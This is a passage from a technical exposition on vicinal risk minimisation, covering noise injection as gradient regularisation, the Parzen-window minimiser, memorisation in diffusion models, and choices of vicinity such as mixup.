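$\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives along each coordinate, which measures how sharply the function curves up or down. For a linear function, $\Delta f=0$ and $\nabla f=w$, which recovers the ridge penalty. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) obtained the same coefficients in *Adding noise to the input of a model*.

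The gradient term is never negative, so it always penalises steepness at the data. The curvature term can have either sign. Noise shifts the average output by about $\tfrac12\sigma^2\Delta f$, which brings it closer to the label if the prediction is too low and the function curves upwards. Suppose the prediction is 0.1 too low at a point where the gradient is zero and $\Delta f=1000$. With $\sigma=0.01$, the formula gives an average squared error of $0.01-0.01=0$. More curvature would make this negative, which is impossible for an average of squares, so the neglected terms must matter by then. Rifai and colleagues warned that the curvature term might reward very sharp bends when predictions are too high or too low on average.

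### Why Bishop dropped the curvature term

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that for small noise the curvature term makes no difference to which function is best. (His formula has an extra factor of one half on this term, apparently a slip, but it doesn't affect the argument.) Let $m(x)$ be the average label at input $x$ under the true distribution. Averaged over the labels, the curvature term becomes

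$$\sigma^2\,\big(f(x)-m(x)\big)\,\Delta f(x).$$

Without noise, the function with the lowest expected squared loss is $m$ itself. A little noise moves the best function away from $m$ by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. At the minimum, the curvature term is therefore of order $\sigma^4$, as small as the terms that the expansion already neglects. This leaves

$$R(f)+\sigma^2\int\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\,dP(x),$$

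which is a Tikhonov regulariser, the general name for penalties on squared derivatives.

Individual residuals need not be small for this to work. If labels are 1 or −1 and a tenth of those at some input are wrong, then $m(x)=0.8$ when the correct label is 1. The residual is −0.2 for the correct labels and 1.8 for the wrong ones, so the residuals average to zero over all the labels at that input.

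The argument assumes a model rich enough to equal $m$ and a data set large enough to supply many labels for every input, or at least for every small neighbourhood. With that much data, a model gains nothing by memorising, because no function can match contradictory labels for the same input, and the best compromise between them is $m$. Bishop studied how noise smooths a network in the limit of large data sets, whereas the networks in the 2017 case against ERM are trained on only one label per photograph.

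The gradient penalty remains in that setting, but for another reason. If a network interpolates, every residual is zero, so the curvature term is zero for each training example. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, use this version of the argument to conclude that training with noise leads to functions that are flat around the training points. Ballyk, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech*, add realistic eye and heartbeat signals to brain recordings. They ignore the curvature term on the grounds that it is small if either the model is locally linear in the directions of the noise or its prediction is nearly correct, and they expect the approximation to improve as training converges.

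The gradient penalty therefore describes the effect of the noise most accurately at labels the network has memorised. Where the noise has prevented the network from fitting a wrong label, the residual stays large (2 if the network outputs 1 and the label is −1), and the curvature term can matter as much as the gradient term.

Experiments still suggest that the gradient penalty accounts for most of the effect of noise in practice. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, added noise to the input and every hidden layer, and separated its average effect into a penalty on squared gradients and a remainder. In networks with six layers, the penalty was larger than the remainder from the start of training through the first 100 steps. Networks trained with the penalty instead of noise had much the same test loss at each step as networks trained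 with noise. Camuto and colleagues call the penalty "explicit" regularisation, and show that it most strongly penalises functions with high-frequency components, meaning rapid wiggles.

Rifai and colleagues found a similar match on handwritten digits. A network trained with noise of $\sigma=0.1$ had a test error of 1.33% on MNIST, against 1.31% with an explicit gradient penalty and 1.82% with neither. On USPS, a smaller set of digits, noise and penalty both gave 4.85%. The two methods are not identical, though. An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, described the terms that noise adds as related to, but distinct from, the usual regularisers. Leen, in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, extended Bishop's result to other small distortions, such as rotations of an image, and stressed that it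 concerns only the best weights, which training might reach by a different path.

### The three-point network under noise

The small ReLU network with weights 2, −6 and 10 fits the labels 1, 0 and 1 at the inputs 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the 0 in the middle is a wrong label. The network's slopes at the three inputs are 2, −4 and 6, all its residuals are zero, and the nearest kinks are 0.5 away from each input. For small $\sigma$ its vicinal risk is therefore

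$$\frac{2^2+(-4)^2+6^2}{3}\,\sigma^2\approx18.7\,\sigma^2.$$

The best constant function outputs 2/3, the average label. Its risk is $(1/9+4/9+1/9)/3\approx0.222$ with or without noise. This particular memorising network has the same risk when $\sigma^2=0.222/18.7$, or $\sigma\approx0.109$, and a higher risk when $\sigma$ is larger.

But training does not have to choose between the two. With an output bias, the same three units can produce any mixture of the zigzag and the constant. If the zigzag has weight $t$ in the mixture, the vicinal risk is

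$$0.222\,(1-t)^2+18.7\,\sigma^2t^2,$$

which is lowest at $t=0.222/(0.222+18.7\sigma^2)$. At $\sigma=0.05$ this gives $t=0.83$, and the output at the middle input is 0.12, still close to its label. At $\sigma=0.109$, $t$ is one half, the middle output is 0.33, and the risk is 0.111, half that of either pure function. Within this family, noise loosens the grip on the wrong label gradually, with no threshold at which memorising suddenly stops.

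The break-even point also depends on how the network fits the labels. If we move the thresholds from 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 to 0, 1 and 2 and solve again, the weights become 1, −2 and 2, and the network fits the same three labels with slopes of only 1 and −1 around the data. Its vicinal risk is about $\sigma^2$, nearly nineteen times smaller than the first network's, and it beats the constant until $\sigma$ is about 0.49. The earlier break-even point of 0.109 therefore reflects the first network's needlessly steep slopes, and is a poor guide to how much noise it takes to make memorising worse than predicting a constant.

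### Flat at the data and steep in between

A network can reduce the penalty much further by changing value only where there are no data. With four hidden units and an output bias, let

$$\begin{aligned}f(x)=1&-5\max(x-1.4,0)+5\max(x-1.6,0)\\&+5\max(x-2.4,0)-5\max(x-2.6,0).\end{aligned}$$

This function equals 1 up to 1.4, falls to 0 by 1.6, stays there until 2.4 and rises back to 1 by 2.6. It fits all three labels and its gradient is zero at every training input, so the second-order penalty is zero for any noise scale.

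The true vicinal risk is slightly above zero. Leen split the noisy loss exactly, for any amount of noise, into the original loss, the average squared change in the output, and a term for the correlation between that change and the residual. For an interpolating function, only the squared change remains. At $\sigma=0.1$, the output of the four-unit network changes only when a noisy copy moves at least four standard deviations in a given direction, and a move that large happens about once in 32,000 draws. The vicinal risk is about one in a million.

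| Function | Vicinal risk, σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three units, thresholds 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| Three units, thresholds 0, 1, 2 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.23 |
| Four units, flat at the data | 0.000001 | 0.0064 | 0.19 |
| Constant 2/3 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The four-unit network has lower risk than the constant even at $\sigma=0.5$, where the noise scale is half the gap between neighbouring inputs. At that scale, another function can achieve lower risk than any of these four functions. The next section derives an exact formula for the function that minimises the risk at a given noise scale.

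Rifai and colleagues saw this loophole in 2011. A gradient penalty guarantees flatness only for infinitesimal moves away from an example, so a tall spike with a flat tip would escape it. They thought that a network with enough capacity could approach such a solution, and proposed penalising second derivatives too, which widens the flat region. A bound in *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* makes the same point without assuming small noise:

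$$(f(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\le2\,(f(x)-y)^2+2\,(f(x+\varepsilon)-f(x))^2.$$

A function has a low vicinal risk if it fits the labels and its output barely changes when noise is added to the inputs, even if the labels are wrong.

A network needs more hidden units to fit the labels if it must also be flat at each training point. With an output bias, two hidden units are enough to fit the three labels, but a function that is flat at each point needs four, because it has to bend twice between neighbouring points, once to leave the first level and once to settle at the next. For $n$ points on a line with alternating labels, requiring flatness raises the number of units from $n-1$ to $2(n-1)$.

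A smooth fit may need many more parameters when the inputs have many dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes about $d$ times as many parameters as merely fitting them, if the inputs are spread out roughly like a high-dimensional Gaussian. For CIFAR-10 this would mean about 118 million parameters, roughly 70 times as many as in the small Inception network. That number is probably too high for photographs, which do not fill the space of possible pixel values. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that for general distributions a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough.

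Bubeck and Sellke's condition is also stricter than the small-noise penalty. They limit the slope everywhere, while the vicinal risk is barely affected by slopes more than a few standard deviations from the data. The four-unit network has a slope of 5 halfway between its points, which adds almost nothing to its vicinal risk. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) is more relevant here because it counts the parameters a ReLU network needs to store labels while keeping its output constant in a ball around each training point. Its construction requires that balls with different labels don't overlap. As long as the noisy copies stay inside such balls, a big enough network can fit every label, including wrong ones. Whether ordinary training finds such a network is a question for experiments on image classifiers.

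### Where the expansion fails

The expansion uses only the value, slope and curvature at the training input, so it fails once the noise reaches places where the function behaves differently. For the four-unit network at $\sigma=0.5$, it gives a penalty of zero, but the true value is 0.19. It can also overestimate the penalty. For the original three-unit network at the same noise scale, it gives 4.7 instead of 2.7, because many noisy copies cross a kink and their outputs move back towards the label. Leen noted that increasing the noise to strengthen the penalty breaks the equivalence for this reason.

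Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, connected Gaussian noise to the heat equation. If we treat the loss around a training input as a temperature, averaging it over the noise gives the temperature after the heat has spread for a time proportional to $\sigma^2$. The expansion extrapolates from the start of this process, and they show that its accuracy depends on how smooth the network is globally, not only at the data.

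ReLU networks have a further problem, because their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and undefined at the kinks. Away from the kinks the function is linear, and for small noise the gradient penalty is almost exact even when the residual is large. At a kink where the slope changes from −1 to 1, noise changes the output by $|\varepsilon|$, and the average loss is

$$r^2+2r\,\mathbb{E}|\varepsilon|+\sigma^2\approx r^2+1.6\,r\sigma+\sigma^2.$$

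The new term is proportional to $\sigma$ instead of $\sigma^2$. With $r=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the true loss is 0.34, whereas a gradient penalty with slope 1 would give 0.26. Few training inputs lie exactly on a kink, but a large network has many kinks, and the effect depends on how many of them the noise can reach.

No expansion is needed to average a single ReLU unit. If its input is $z$ plus normal noise with standard deviation $s$, its average output is

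$$z\,\Phi(z/s)+s\,\varphi(z/s),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. This is a rounded version of the ReLU, with a value of $0.4s$ at the kink instead of 0. Kolomyaki, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking*, used this formula for noise that multiplies the inputs instead of adding to them. They showed that the average loss of a two-layer network equals the loss of a smoothed network plus a penalty that depends on the data, up to an error they could bound. With additive noise there is a simple exact counterpart for any function. The vicinal loss is the squared error of the average output plus the variance of the output, kinks or no kinks.

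Classifiers trained with the logarithmic loss can also leave the range of the expansion by becoming confident. For two classes, Bishop's penalty amounts to

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla z\|^2,$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of a class and $z$ is the logit, the raw score from which the network computes it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the network is undecided and 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so a steep score seems almost free at a confidently fitted label. Suppose the score is 20 times the distance from the class boundary, an example lies 0.3 on the correct side, and $\sigma=0.2$. The expansion gives an average loss of about 0.02. The true average is about 0.17, because one noisy copy in fifteen crosses the boundary and the network is confidently wrong about most of those. Real noise is harder on confident, steep classifiers than the penalty that is supposed to stand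 in for it.

Very heavy noise overwhelms the individual examples. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) found that ordinary networks stayed well above chance even when more than 90% of each training input was corrupted. An analysis of infinitely wide networks explains how this happens. Under heavy corruption, these networks assign a new input to the class whose average training input is closest, and one mislabelled photograph among thousands barely changes that average.

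## What an unrestricted model learns from noisy copies of the data

Unlike ERM, Gaussian vicinal risk constrains a large model's output between the training points. The noise gives every point of the input space positive density, so the risk depends on the model's output everywhere. If the model can be any function, we can work out the best output at each point separately.

### The exact minimiser

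With squared loss, the vicinal risk is an integral over all positions $u$ where a noisy copy might land:

$$R_\nu(f)=\int\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(u)-y_i\big)^2g_\sigma(u-x_i)\,du.$$

An unrestricted function can change its value at one position without changing it anywhere else, so it is enough to minimise the sum for each $u$. Setting the derivative with respect to $f(u)$ to zero gives

$$f^*(u)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i(u)\,y_i,\qquad w_i(u)=\frac{e^{-\|u-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|u-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}}.$$

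This is a weighted average of the training labels, with weights that decrease with distance. Statisticians call it the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. The weight $w_i(u)$ is also the probability that a noisy copy found at $u$ came from example $i$.

Under the 0-1 loss, the best output at $u$ is the label whose examples have the largest total weight there. This rule is the Parzen-window classifier, which Chapelle and colleagues gave as the minimiser when the class contains all functions. Under the logarithmic loss, the best predicted probability of each label is its total weight, so the most probable label is also the best output under the 0-1 loss.

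For the three inputs 1, 2 and 3 with labels 1, 0 and 1, the minimiser at $\sigma=0.5$ outputs 0.21 at the middle input. Its vicinal risk is 0.14, compared with 0.19 for the four-unit network that was flat at the data. No function can have a lower risk than the minimiser, because noisy copies of differently labelled points land in the same places.

As $\sigma$ goes to 0, the closest training point gets all the weight and the minimiser becomes the nearest-neighbour rule. An unrestricted model therefore memorises every training label again, including the wrong ones. For linear classifiers, the same limit gave the boundary with the widest margin, so the effect of vanishing noise depends strongly on how large the class of functions is.

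### How much noise outvotes a wrong label

Suppose again that the 0 in the middle is a wrong label. Its two neighbours are at distance 1, so at the middle input its own label has weight

$$\frac{1}{1+2e^{-1/2\sigma^2}}.$$

This is 0.99 at $\sigma=0.3$ and 0.45 at $\sigma=1$. It falls below one half when $\sigma$ exceeds $1/\sqrt{2\ln2}\approx0.85$, and the classifier's prediction then switches from the wrong label to the right one. Without the middle point, the classifier would predict 1 at any noise scale, so Feldman's memorisation value for that point drops from 1 to 0 at the switch.

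The same algebra covers a wrongly labelled point with $n-1$ correctly labelled neighbours, all at distance $D$. Its own label has weight $1/(1+(n-1)e^{-D^2/2\sigma^2})$, which equals one half when

$$\sigma=\frac{D}{\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}}.$$

This formula is calculated directly from the weights and is not a published result. The noise scale at which the wrong label gives way falls slowly as neighbours are added, from $0.85D$ with two neighbours to $0.27D$ with a thousand and $0.19D$ with a million. If the neighbours are at different distances and $D$ is the distance to the closest point with another label, the formula gives a lower limit on this noise scale, and the wrong label survives at any smaller one.

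With 1,000 training points spread evenly on a line between 0 and 1 and noise of standard deviation $\sigma=0.01$, a point's own label has only about 4% of the weight at that point. Even this small amount of noise is enough for the neighbouring labels to outweigh nearly every isolated wrong label.

### Distances between photographs

Photographs have thousands of pixel values, and the squared distance between two of them adds up the squared differences over all these values. If two images differ by a typical amount $\delta$ in each of $d$ values, then $D=\delta\sqrt d$, and the switch comes at

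$$\sigma=\delta\sqrt{\frac{d}{2\ln(n-1)}}.$$

A full-size CIFAR-10 image has $d = 3{,}072$ values. With $n = 50{,}000$ images, the noise on each value must be about 12 times $\delta$, the typical difference between two images. Noise as small as $\delta$ would be enough only if $\ln(n-1)$ were at least $d/2$, which would require about $10^{667}$ images.

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) measured how far images in several standard datasets are from the nearest image of another class, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Dividing these distances by $\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$ gives an estimate of the least noise at which noisy copies of other images could outvote an image's own label.

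| Dataset | Images | Values per image | Distance to nearest image of another class | Least σ that could outvote a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 784 | 3.03 to 10.18 | 0.71 to 2.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10,000 | 784 | 2.00 to 10.70 | 0.47 to 2.5 |
| German traffic signs | 10,000 | 3,072 | 0.90 to 19.54 | 0.21 to 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 3,072 | 3.61 to 18.57 | 0.84 to 4.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 98,139 | 12,288 | 5.24 to 47.49 | 1.1 to 9.9 |

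At $\sigma=1$, the standard deviation of the noise equals the whole range from black to white. In CIFAR-10, even the image closest to another class needs $\sigma=0.84$, and the most isolated image needs $\sigma$ above 4.

These figures are rough. A mislabelled cat might need less noise if another cat is closer to it than any image of another class. But the calculation also treats every other image as if it were at the nearest distance, so it underestimates the required noise. According to *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models* (2020), the median distance between two CIFAR-10 training images is about 18. If all the other 49,999 images were that far away, the wrong label would keep at least half the weight until $\sigma$ reached 3.9.

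Even then, the right label might not have the most weight. If ten classes were equally common and equally far away, the correct class would have about 5% of the weight at that point, and the wrong label would still have the most. The model can correct the label only if images of the right class are closer than the others, and heavy noise makes such differences in distance matter less.

Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, studied the same weights at noisy copies instead of clean images. A noisy copy is somewhat easier to misattribute, because the noise sometimes moves it towards another image. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with pixel values from −1 to 1, a range of 2. For a typical image, their theorem guarantees with 95% probability that the original keeps at least 95% of the weight at noise scales up to 2.25. So even noise with a standard deviation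 larger than the full pixel range leaves almost no doubt about which image a copy came from.

This is possible because noise in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the line between two given images. A noise vector has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt d$. For 3,072 values, a bound that Dodson and co-authors use puts the length between $53\sigma$ and $58\sigma$ with a probability of at least 98.6%. At $\sigma=0.1$ the length is about 5.5, more than the smallest distance between two CIFAR-10 classes in the table. But for two images at that smallest distance, the noise moves a copy of one by only about 0.1 along the line between them. The copy ends up about 5.5 from its original and 6.6 from the other image, and at this noise scale the difference gives the original practically all the weight.

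The noisy copies therefore lie in thin shells around the training images, and almost none land near the clean images. Dodson and colleagues proved that if the shells do not overlap, infinitely many functions minimise the loss on them. The exact minimiser is unique in theory, but any realistic number of noisy copies gives a network almost no information about what to output on a clean photograph, so its output there depends on its inductive bias, much as under ERM.

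More data would eventually bring the Parzen-window estimate close to the true distribution, but very slowly. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a convergence rate of $n^{-1/d}$. At this rate, halving the error takes $2^d$ times as much data, which is 1,024 times for ten dimensions and about $10^{925}$ times for 3,072 dimensions. Photographs fill only a small part of the space of pixel values, so their effective dimension is lower, but apparently not low enough. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) cites extensive experiments in which models built on the exact minimiser failed to generalise on data of realistic dimension.

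### Diffusion models

Those experiments concern diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. They provide a large-scale test of what networks learn from noisy copies. In training, the network receives a training image with Gaussian noise added and has to predict the clean image, usually under squared loss and at many noise scales. This is vicinal risk minimisation with the image itself as the label, so the exact minimiser is the same weighted average:

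$$m_\sigma(u)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i(u)\,x_i.$$

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise at a large $\sigma$ and gradually lowers $\sigma$. In the version that Dodson and colleagues describe, each 1% reduction in $\sigma$ moves the current image 1% of the way towards the network's prediction. If the network is the exact minimiser, its prediction at high noise is close to the average of all training images. At low noise, its prediction is almost exactly the training image closest to the current image, and the remaining steps lead to that training image.

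The exact minimiser can therefore only generate copies of its training data, as *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) states. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) add in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that copying stops if $n$ grows exponentially with the dimension.

A diffusion model at the exact minimum of its training loss turns almost any starting noise into a training image, so it cannot produce anything new. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, contrast this with benign overfitting, in which a model fits wrong labels and still predicts well.

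*Provable Separations* shows that the copying denoiser also has a lower training loss than the best denoiser for the true distribution. For data in well-separated clusters, this gap remains large at low noise unless $n$ is at least exponential in the dimension. But diffusion models trained on large datasets mostly generate new images, so something must prevent them from reaching the minimum. Marion and Wu group the proposed explanations under capacity, optimisation and architecture.

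Dodson and colleagues measured how far trained networks stay from the minimum. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. A network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images produced copies 92.2% of the time, and one trained on 50,000 produced none. Even the network trained on 1,000 images differed from the exact minimiser. When it denoised test images in a single step, it produced a near-copy of a training image at most 26% of the time, at noise scales between about 1 and 5, and almost never at very low noise. The exact minimiser produced near-copies nearly 100% of the time at every noise scale below 0.3.

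They then replaced the other network with the 50,000-image network at noise scales from 0.14 to 8.4, which reduced the copying rate from 92.2% to zero. The reverse exchange raised it from zero to 92.2%. Exchanges at higher or lower noise made almost no difference. Their explanation is that at high noise the weights are spread over many images, so even the exact minimiser does not copy. At low noise the shells around the training images cover too little of the space for the network to learn the exact minimiser elsewhere. Copying needs both concentrated weights and good coverage, which occur together only at intermediate noise. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of cars, leaving out noise scales from 1 to 5 during training reduced copying from 78.8% to 0.7% and improved a standard measure of image quality.

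### Capacity and training time

A network might be too small to represent the exact minimiser. *Provable Separations* constructs networks that approximate it with a number of parameters roughly proportional to $n$, whereas the size of its network for the true answer doesn't depend on $n$. These sizes are sufficient but not shown to be necessary, so a smaller network might also be able to copy. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares the training loss of a model that has learned the true clusters with that of a model that has stored $M$ of the training images. Above some value of $M$, the second model has the lower loss, so training would favour copying once a network can store that many images.

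In one experiment from *Provable Separations*, lowering a trained network's capacity reduced copying only modestly. A diffusion transformer trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images produced copies of its training images 73.8% of the time. Removing the 20% of its attention heads that contributed least at low noise, then training it further, reduced this to 68.6%. Removing a random 20% reduced it to 66.9%, though with worse image quality.

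Limited capacity should do much less to stop a classifier from memorising its training data, because a network far too small to store the images could easily store their labels. A CIFAR-10 label contains about 3.3 bits, while an uncompressed image contains up to 24,576.

Training time seems to matter more for diffusion models of ordinary size. Bonnaire and colleagues trained a network with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. Image quality peaked after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of photographs. Copying started after about 300 steps per training photograph, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and nearly 10 million for 32,768. Stopping between these two points gave good images without copies. The number of steps needed to reach each point was inversely proportional to the network's width.

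Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the exact minimiser, which has a smooth part close to the true answer and an irregular part that depends on the particular training images. Networks learn smooth functions first, and the irregular part takes longer to learn as $n$ grows. They derive both time scales for a simplified model with a frozen first layer. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also finds that the time to memorise grows in proportion to $n$, and its theory predicts that fitting the exact minimiser takes longer at lower noise.

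Marion and Wu confirmed the proportionality on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, but their results on batch size, the number of examples used in each step, conflict with the earlier work. In their experiments, larger batches made copying start proportionally earlier, so its onset depended on the number of passes through the data. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* found that batch size made no difference. Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying started later with more data even when every step used the whole training set, and concluded that repetition was not the cause. The difference might come from the training algorithms, though nobody seems to have tested this directly. Bonnaire and colleagues mainly used plain gradient descent with momentum, while Marion and Wu used Adam, which rescales each weight's steps.

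Capacity alone also doesn't explain another of Marion and Wu's results. Larger networks started copying sooner but produced better images before that point. If only the ratio of capacity to data mattered, enlarging the network should have the same effect as shrinking the dataset, which made the images worse.

Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that large diffusion models do not copy because, with so much data, training stops long before copying would begin. This fits *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), which reports that networks memorised sets of 1,000 to 5,000 images after enough training but not sets of 10,000 to 50,000. But such experiments cannot show whether a network will never copy or just needs more training. The explanation is also incomplete for commercial systems. Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, two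 widely used image generators, reproduced some of their training images. Duplicates in the training data probably contribute, because a repeated image has more weight in the minimiser, which is why developers remove duplicates.

*Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) warns that results for unconditional models, or models conditioned only on class labels, may not carry over to models that generate images to match other kinds of input.

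### Architecture

A network's architecture can prevent it from reaching the exact minimiser, even with unlimited training. Hunt and colleagues analysed a model that computes each pixel of its output using only the patch of the noisy image around that pixel. The model compares this patch with the patch at the same position in every training image, weights the training images according to those distances, and outputs the weighted average for the pixel. Different pixels can give most weight to different training images, so the full output need not match any training image.

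They found a sharp threshold for when this model memorises. Let $I$ be the mutual information between the noisy patch and the original image, which measures how much the patch reveals about the image it came from. For large datasets and large patches, the model memorises when $I>\ln n$ and generalises when $I<\ln n$. With $n = 50{,}000$ training images, the threshold is about 15.6 bits, and doubling the data raises it by one bit. A whole photograph with moderate noise reveals far more than that, but a small patch may not.

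For a given noise scale, there is therefore a largest safe patch width $L$, which Hunt and colleagues show is typically proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{\ln n}$. The outvoting formula, $\sigma=D/\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$, leads to the same rule because a square patch of width $L$ has $L^2$ pixels, which makes the distance $D$ between patches proportional to $L$. In one of their examples at $\sigma=1$, patches 7 pixels wide denoised best. Patches 15 pixels wide restored a training image perfectly but a test image badly, and patches 5 pixels wide did poorly on both.

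Early in training, real networks behave like this model. The model's predictions of individual images best matched those the networks generated after about 10 to 30 passes through the data, with a median $r^2$ between 0.85 and 0.93, and the match then slowly worsened. This held for transformers and other networks that can use the whole image, so early training seems to restrict even these networks to local information.

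Convolutional networks also apply the same filters at every position, so they can use a patch from a training image anywhere in a new one. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) analyses this effect for images whose pixels take a fixed number of values. With two values per pixel, there are $2^{784}$ possible images of 28 by 28 pixels but only 512 possible patches of 3 by 3. A modest training set can therefore contain nearly all the patches that matter while containing almost none of the possible images. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the images these networks generate as mosaics of local training patches. It also reports evidence that the data contribute to this locality: the best linear denoiser already works locally on natural photographs but not on aligned faces, and invisible changes to the training set's pixel statistics alter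 which pixels a network relies on.

Locality protects an image generator from memorisation because each output pixel can depend on a different patch. A classifier has to combine the patches into one label for the whole image, and the combination can identify a particular training image even if no single patch does. The small Inception network memorised 50,000 random labels even though it used local filters.

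## Choosing the vicinity and the errors a wrong choice brings

Choosing a vicinity distribution means making an assumption about the true distribution $P$. With Gaussian noise, the assumption is that inputs close to a training input have the same label. If this is true, VRM gives the model information that the $n$ examples alone do not contain. If it is false, VRM trains the model on wrong labels, and more data will not correct them.

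Suppose the inputs lie evenly between −1 and 1, and the right label is 1 within 0.1 of zero and −1 everywhere else. With enough data, an ERM method that picks the best-fitting interval will find this rule almost exactly. If we instead train on copies of the inputs with Gaussian noise of $\sigma=0.2$ added, only 38% of the copies that land at zero have the label 1, because most come from outside the band. The share is even lower elsewhere, so the classifier with the lowest vicinal risk predicts −1 everywhere and is wrong on 10% of inputs. It predicts 1 near zero only if $\sigma$ is below about 0.15. Noise removes the effect of isolated wrong labels for the same reason, so noise strong enough to do this may also remove the effect of small groups of correctly labelled examples.

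### Noise, transformations and mixtures

Adding equal noise in every direction takes no knowledge of the data, but distance alone is a poor guide to which images share a label. Take a handwritten 1 drawn as a stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels high. Moving it sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixel values between black and white, so the shifted image is $\sqrt{40}\approx6.3$ from the original. In the measurements by Risse and colleagues, the nearest image of another digit was between 3.0 and 10.2 away. A ball wide enough to include the shifted stroke might therefore include other digits too. (In thousands of dimensions, random noise would almost never find either of them.)

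Someone who knows that the images are photographs or digits can choose the transformations directly: shifts, crops, mirror images, small rotations. The artificial image may then be far from the original and still have the right label. For small transformations, Chapelle and colleagues noted that VRM includes an existing method called Tangent-Prop. As an image rotates slightly, its pixel values move along a nearly straight line, whose direction is the tangent vector. If the noise moves an input only along a tangent vector $t$ of length 1, the second-order penalty changes from $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$ to

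$$\sigma^2\,(t\cdot\nabla f)^2.$$

With $t=(1,0)$, a function whose gradient is $(0,4)$ incurs no penalty, whereas spherical noise would give it a penalty of $16\sigma^2$. The function can remain arbitrarily steep in directions that might change the label.

The knowledge used to choose a vicinity can also be wrong. A half-turn makes a 6 into a 9, a mirror image makes a "b" into a "d", and a crop can cut the cat out of a photograph. Lin and colleagues found that, in linear models, the harm from such a shift in the data depends on the task. The shift often does little harm in classification, because only the sign of the output matters. In regression with more weights than examples, popular augmentations often add a large bias.

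Mixup makes a different assumption. Hongyi Zhang and colleagues form an artificial example from two training examples drawn at random:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Each label is a list of class probabilities, such as $(1,0)$ for a cat and $(0,1)$ for a dog. The weight $\lambda$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, drawn from a $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution. At $\alpha=1$, every value is equally likely. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, $\lambda$ is nearly always close to 0 or 1 and mixup approaches ERM, while a large $\alpha$ keeps $\lambda$ close to one half.

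Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2 in a cat photograph and 0.8 in a dog photograph, and $\lambda=0.7$. The mixed pixel is $0.7\times0.2+0.3\times0.8=0.38$, and the mixed label is $(0.7,0.3)$. Under the logarithmic loss, the best prediction for this image is 70% cat and 30% dog. Even that prediction has a loss of 0.61, so the network cannot reduce the mixup loss to zero.

| Vicinity | Position of the artificial inputs | Label | Example of a mistake |
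|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical Gaussian noise | In all directions around one example | Same as the original | The noise reaches a neighbouring class |
| Label-preserving transformations | Along chosen changes, such as shifts or flips | Same as the original | A half-turn makes a 6 into a 9 |
| Mixup | On the line between two examples | Weighted average of the two | A mixture of two classes looks like a third |

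Mixup needs no expert to define a neighbour, and it gives the model labels for the space between classes. But it assumes that the label changes linearly between any two training examples. Hongyi Zhang and colleagues defend this as one of the simplest ways a model can behave. In their experiments, mixing only examples with the same label did not produce the same gains, so mixing across classes seems to matter. On ImageNet, values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.4 helped, but large values made the network underfit.

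Mixed photographs look like double exposures, which $P$ almost never produces. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* gives evidence that they are unfamiliar to networks. In its experiments, "student" networks learned from the predictions of "teachers" trained only on ordinary images. On mixed images, the teachers' predictions mostly reflected confusion about the strange inputs rather than similarities between classes. The students still became more accurate and much less overconfident, so a vicinity can be useful even if it imitates $P$ poorly.

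### What the generalisation bound adds

Chao Zhang and colleagues derived a bound that separates the effect of a poor vicinity from the effect of capacity. For losses between 0 and 1, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

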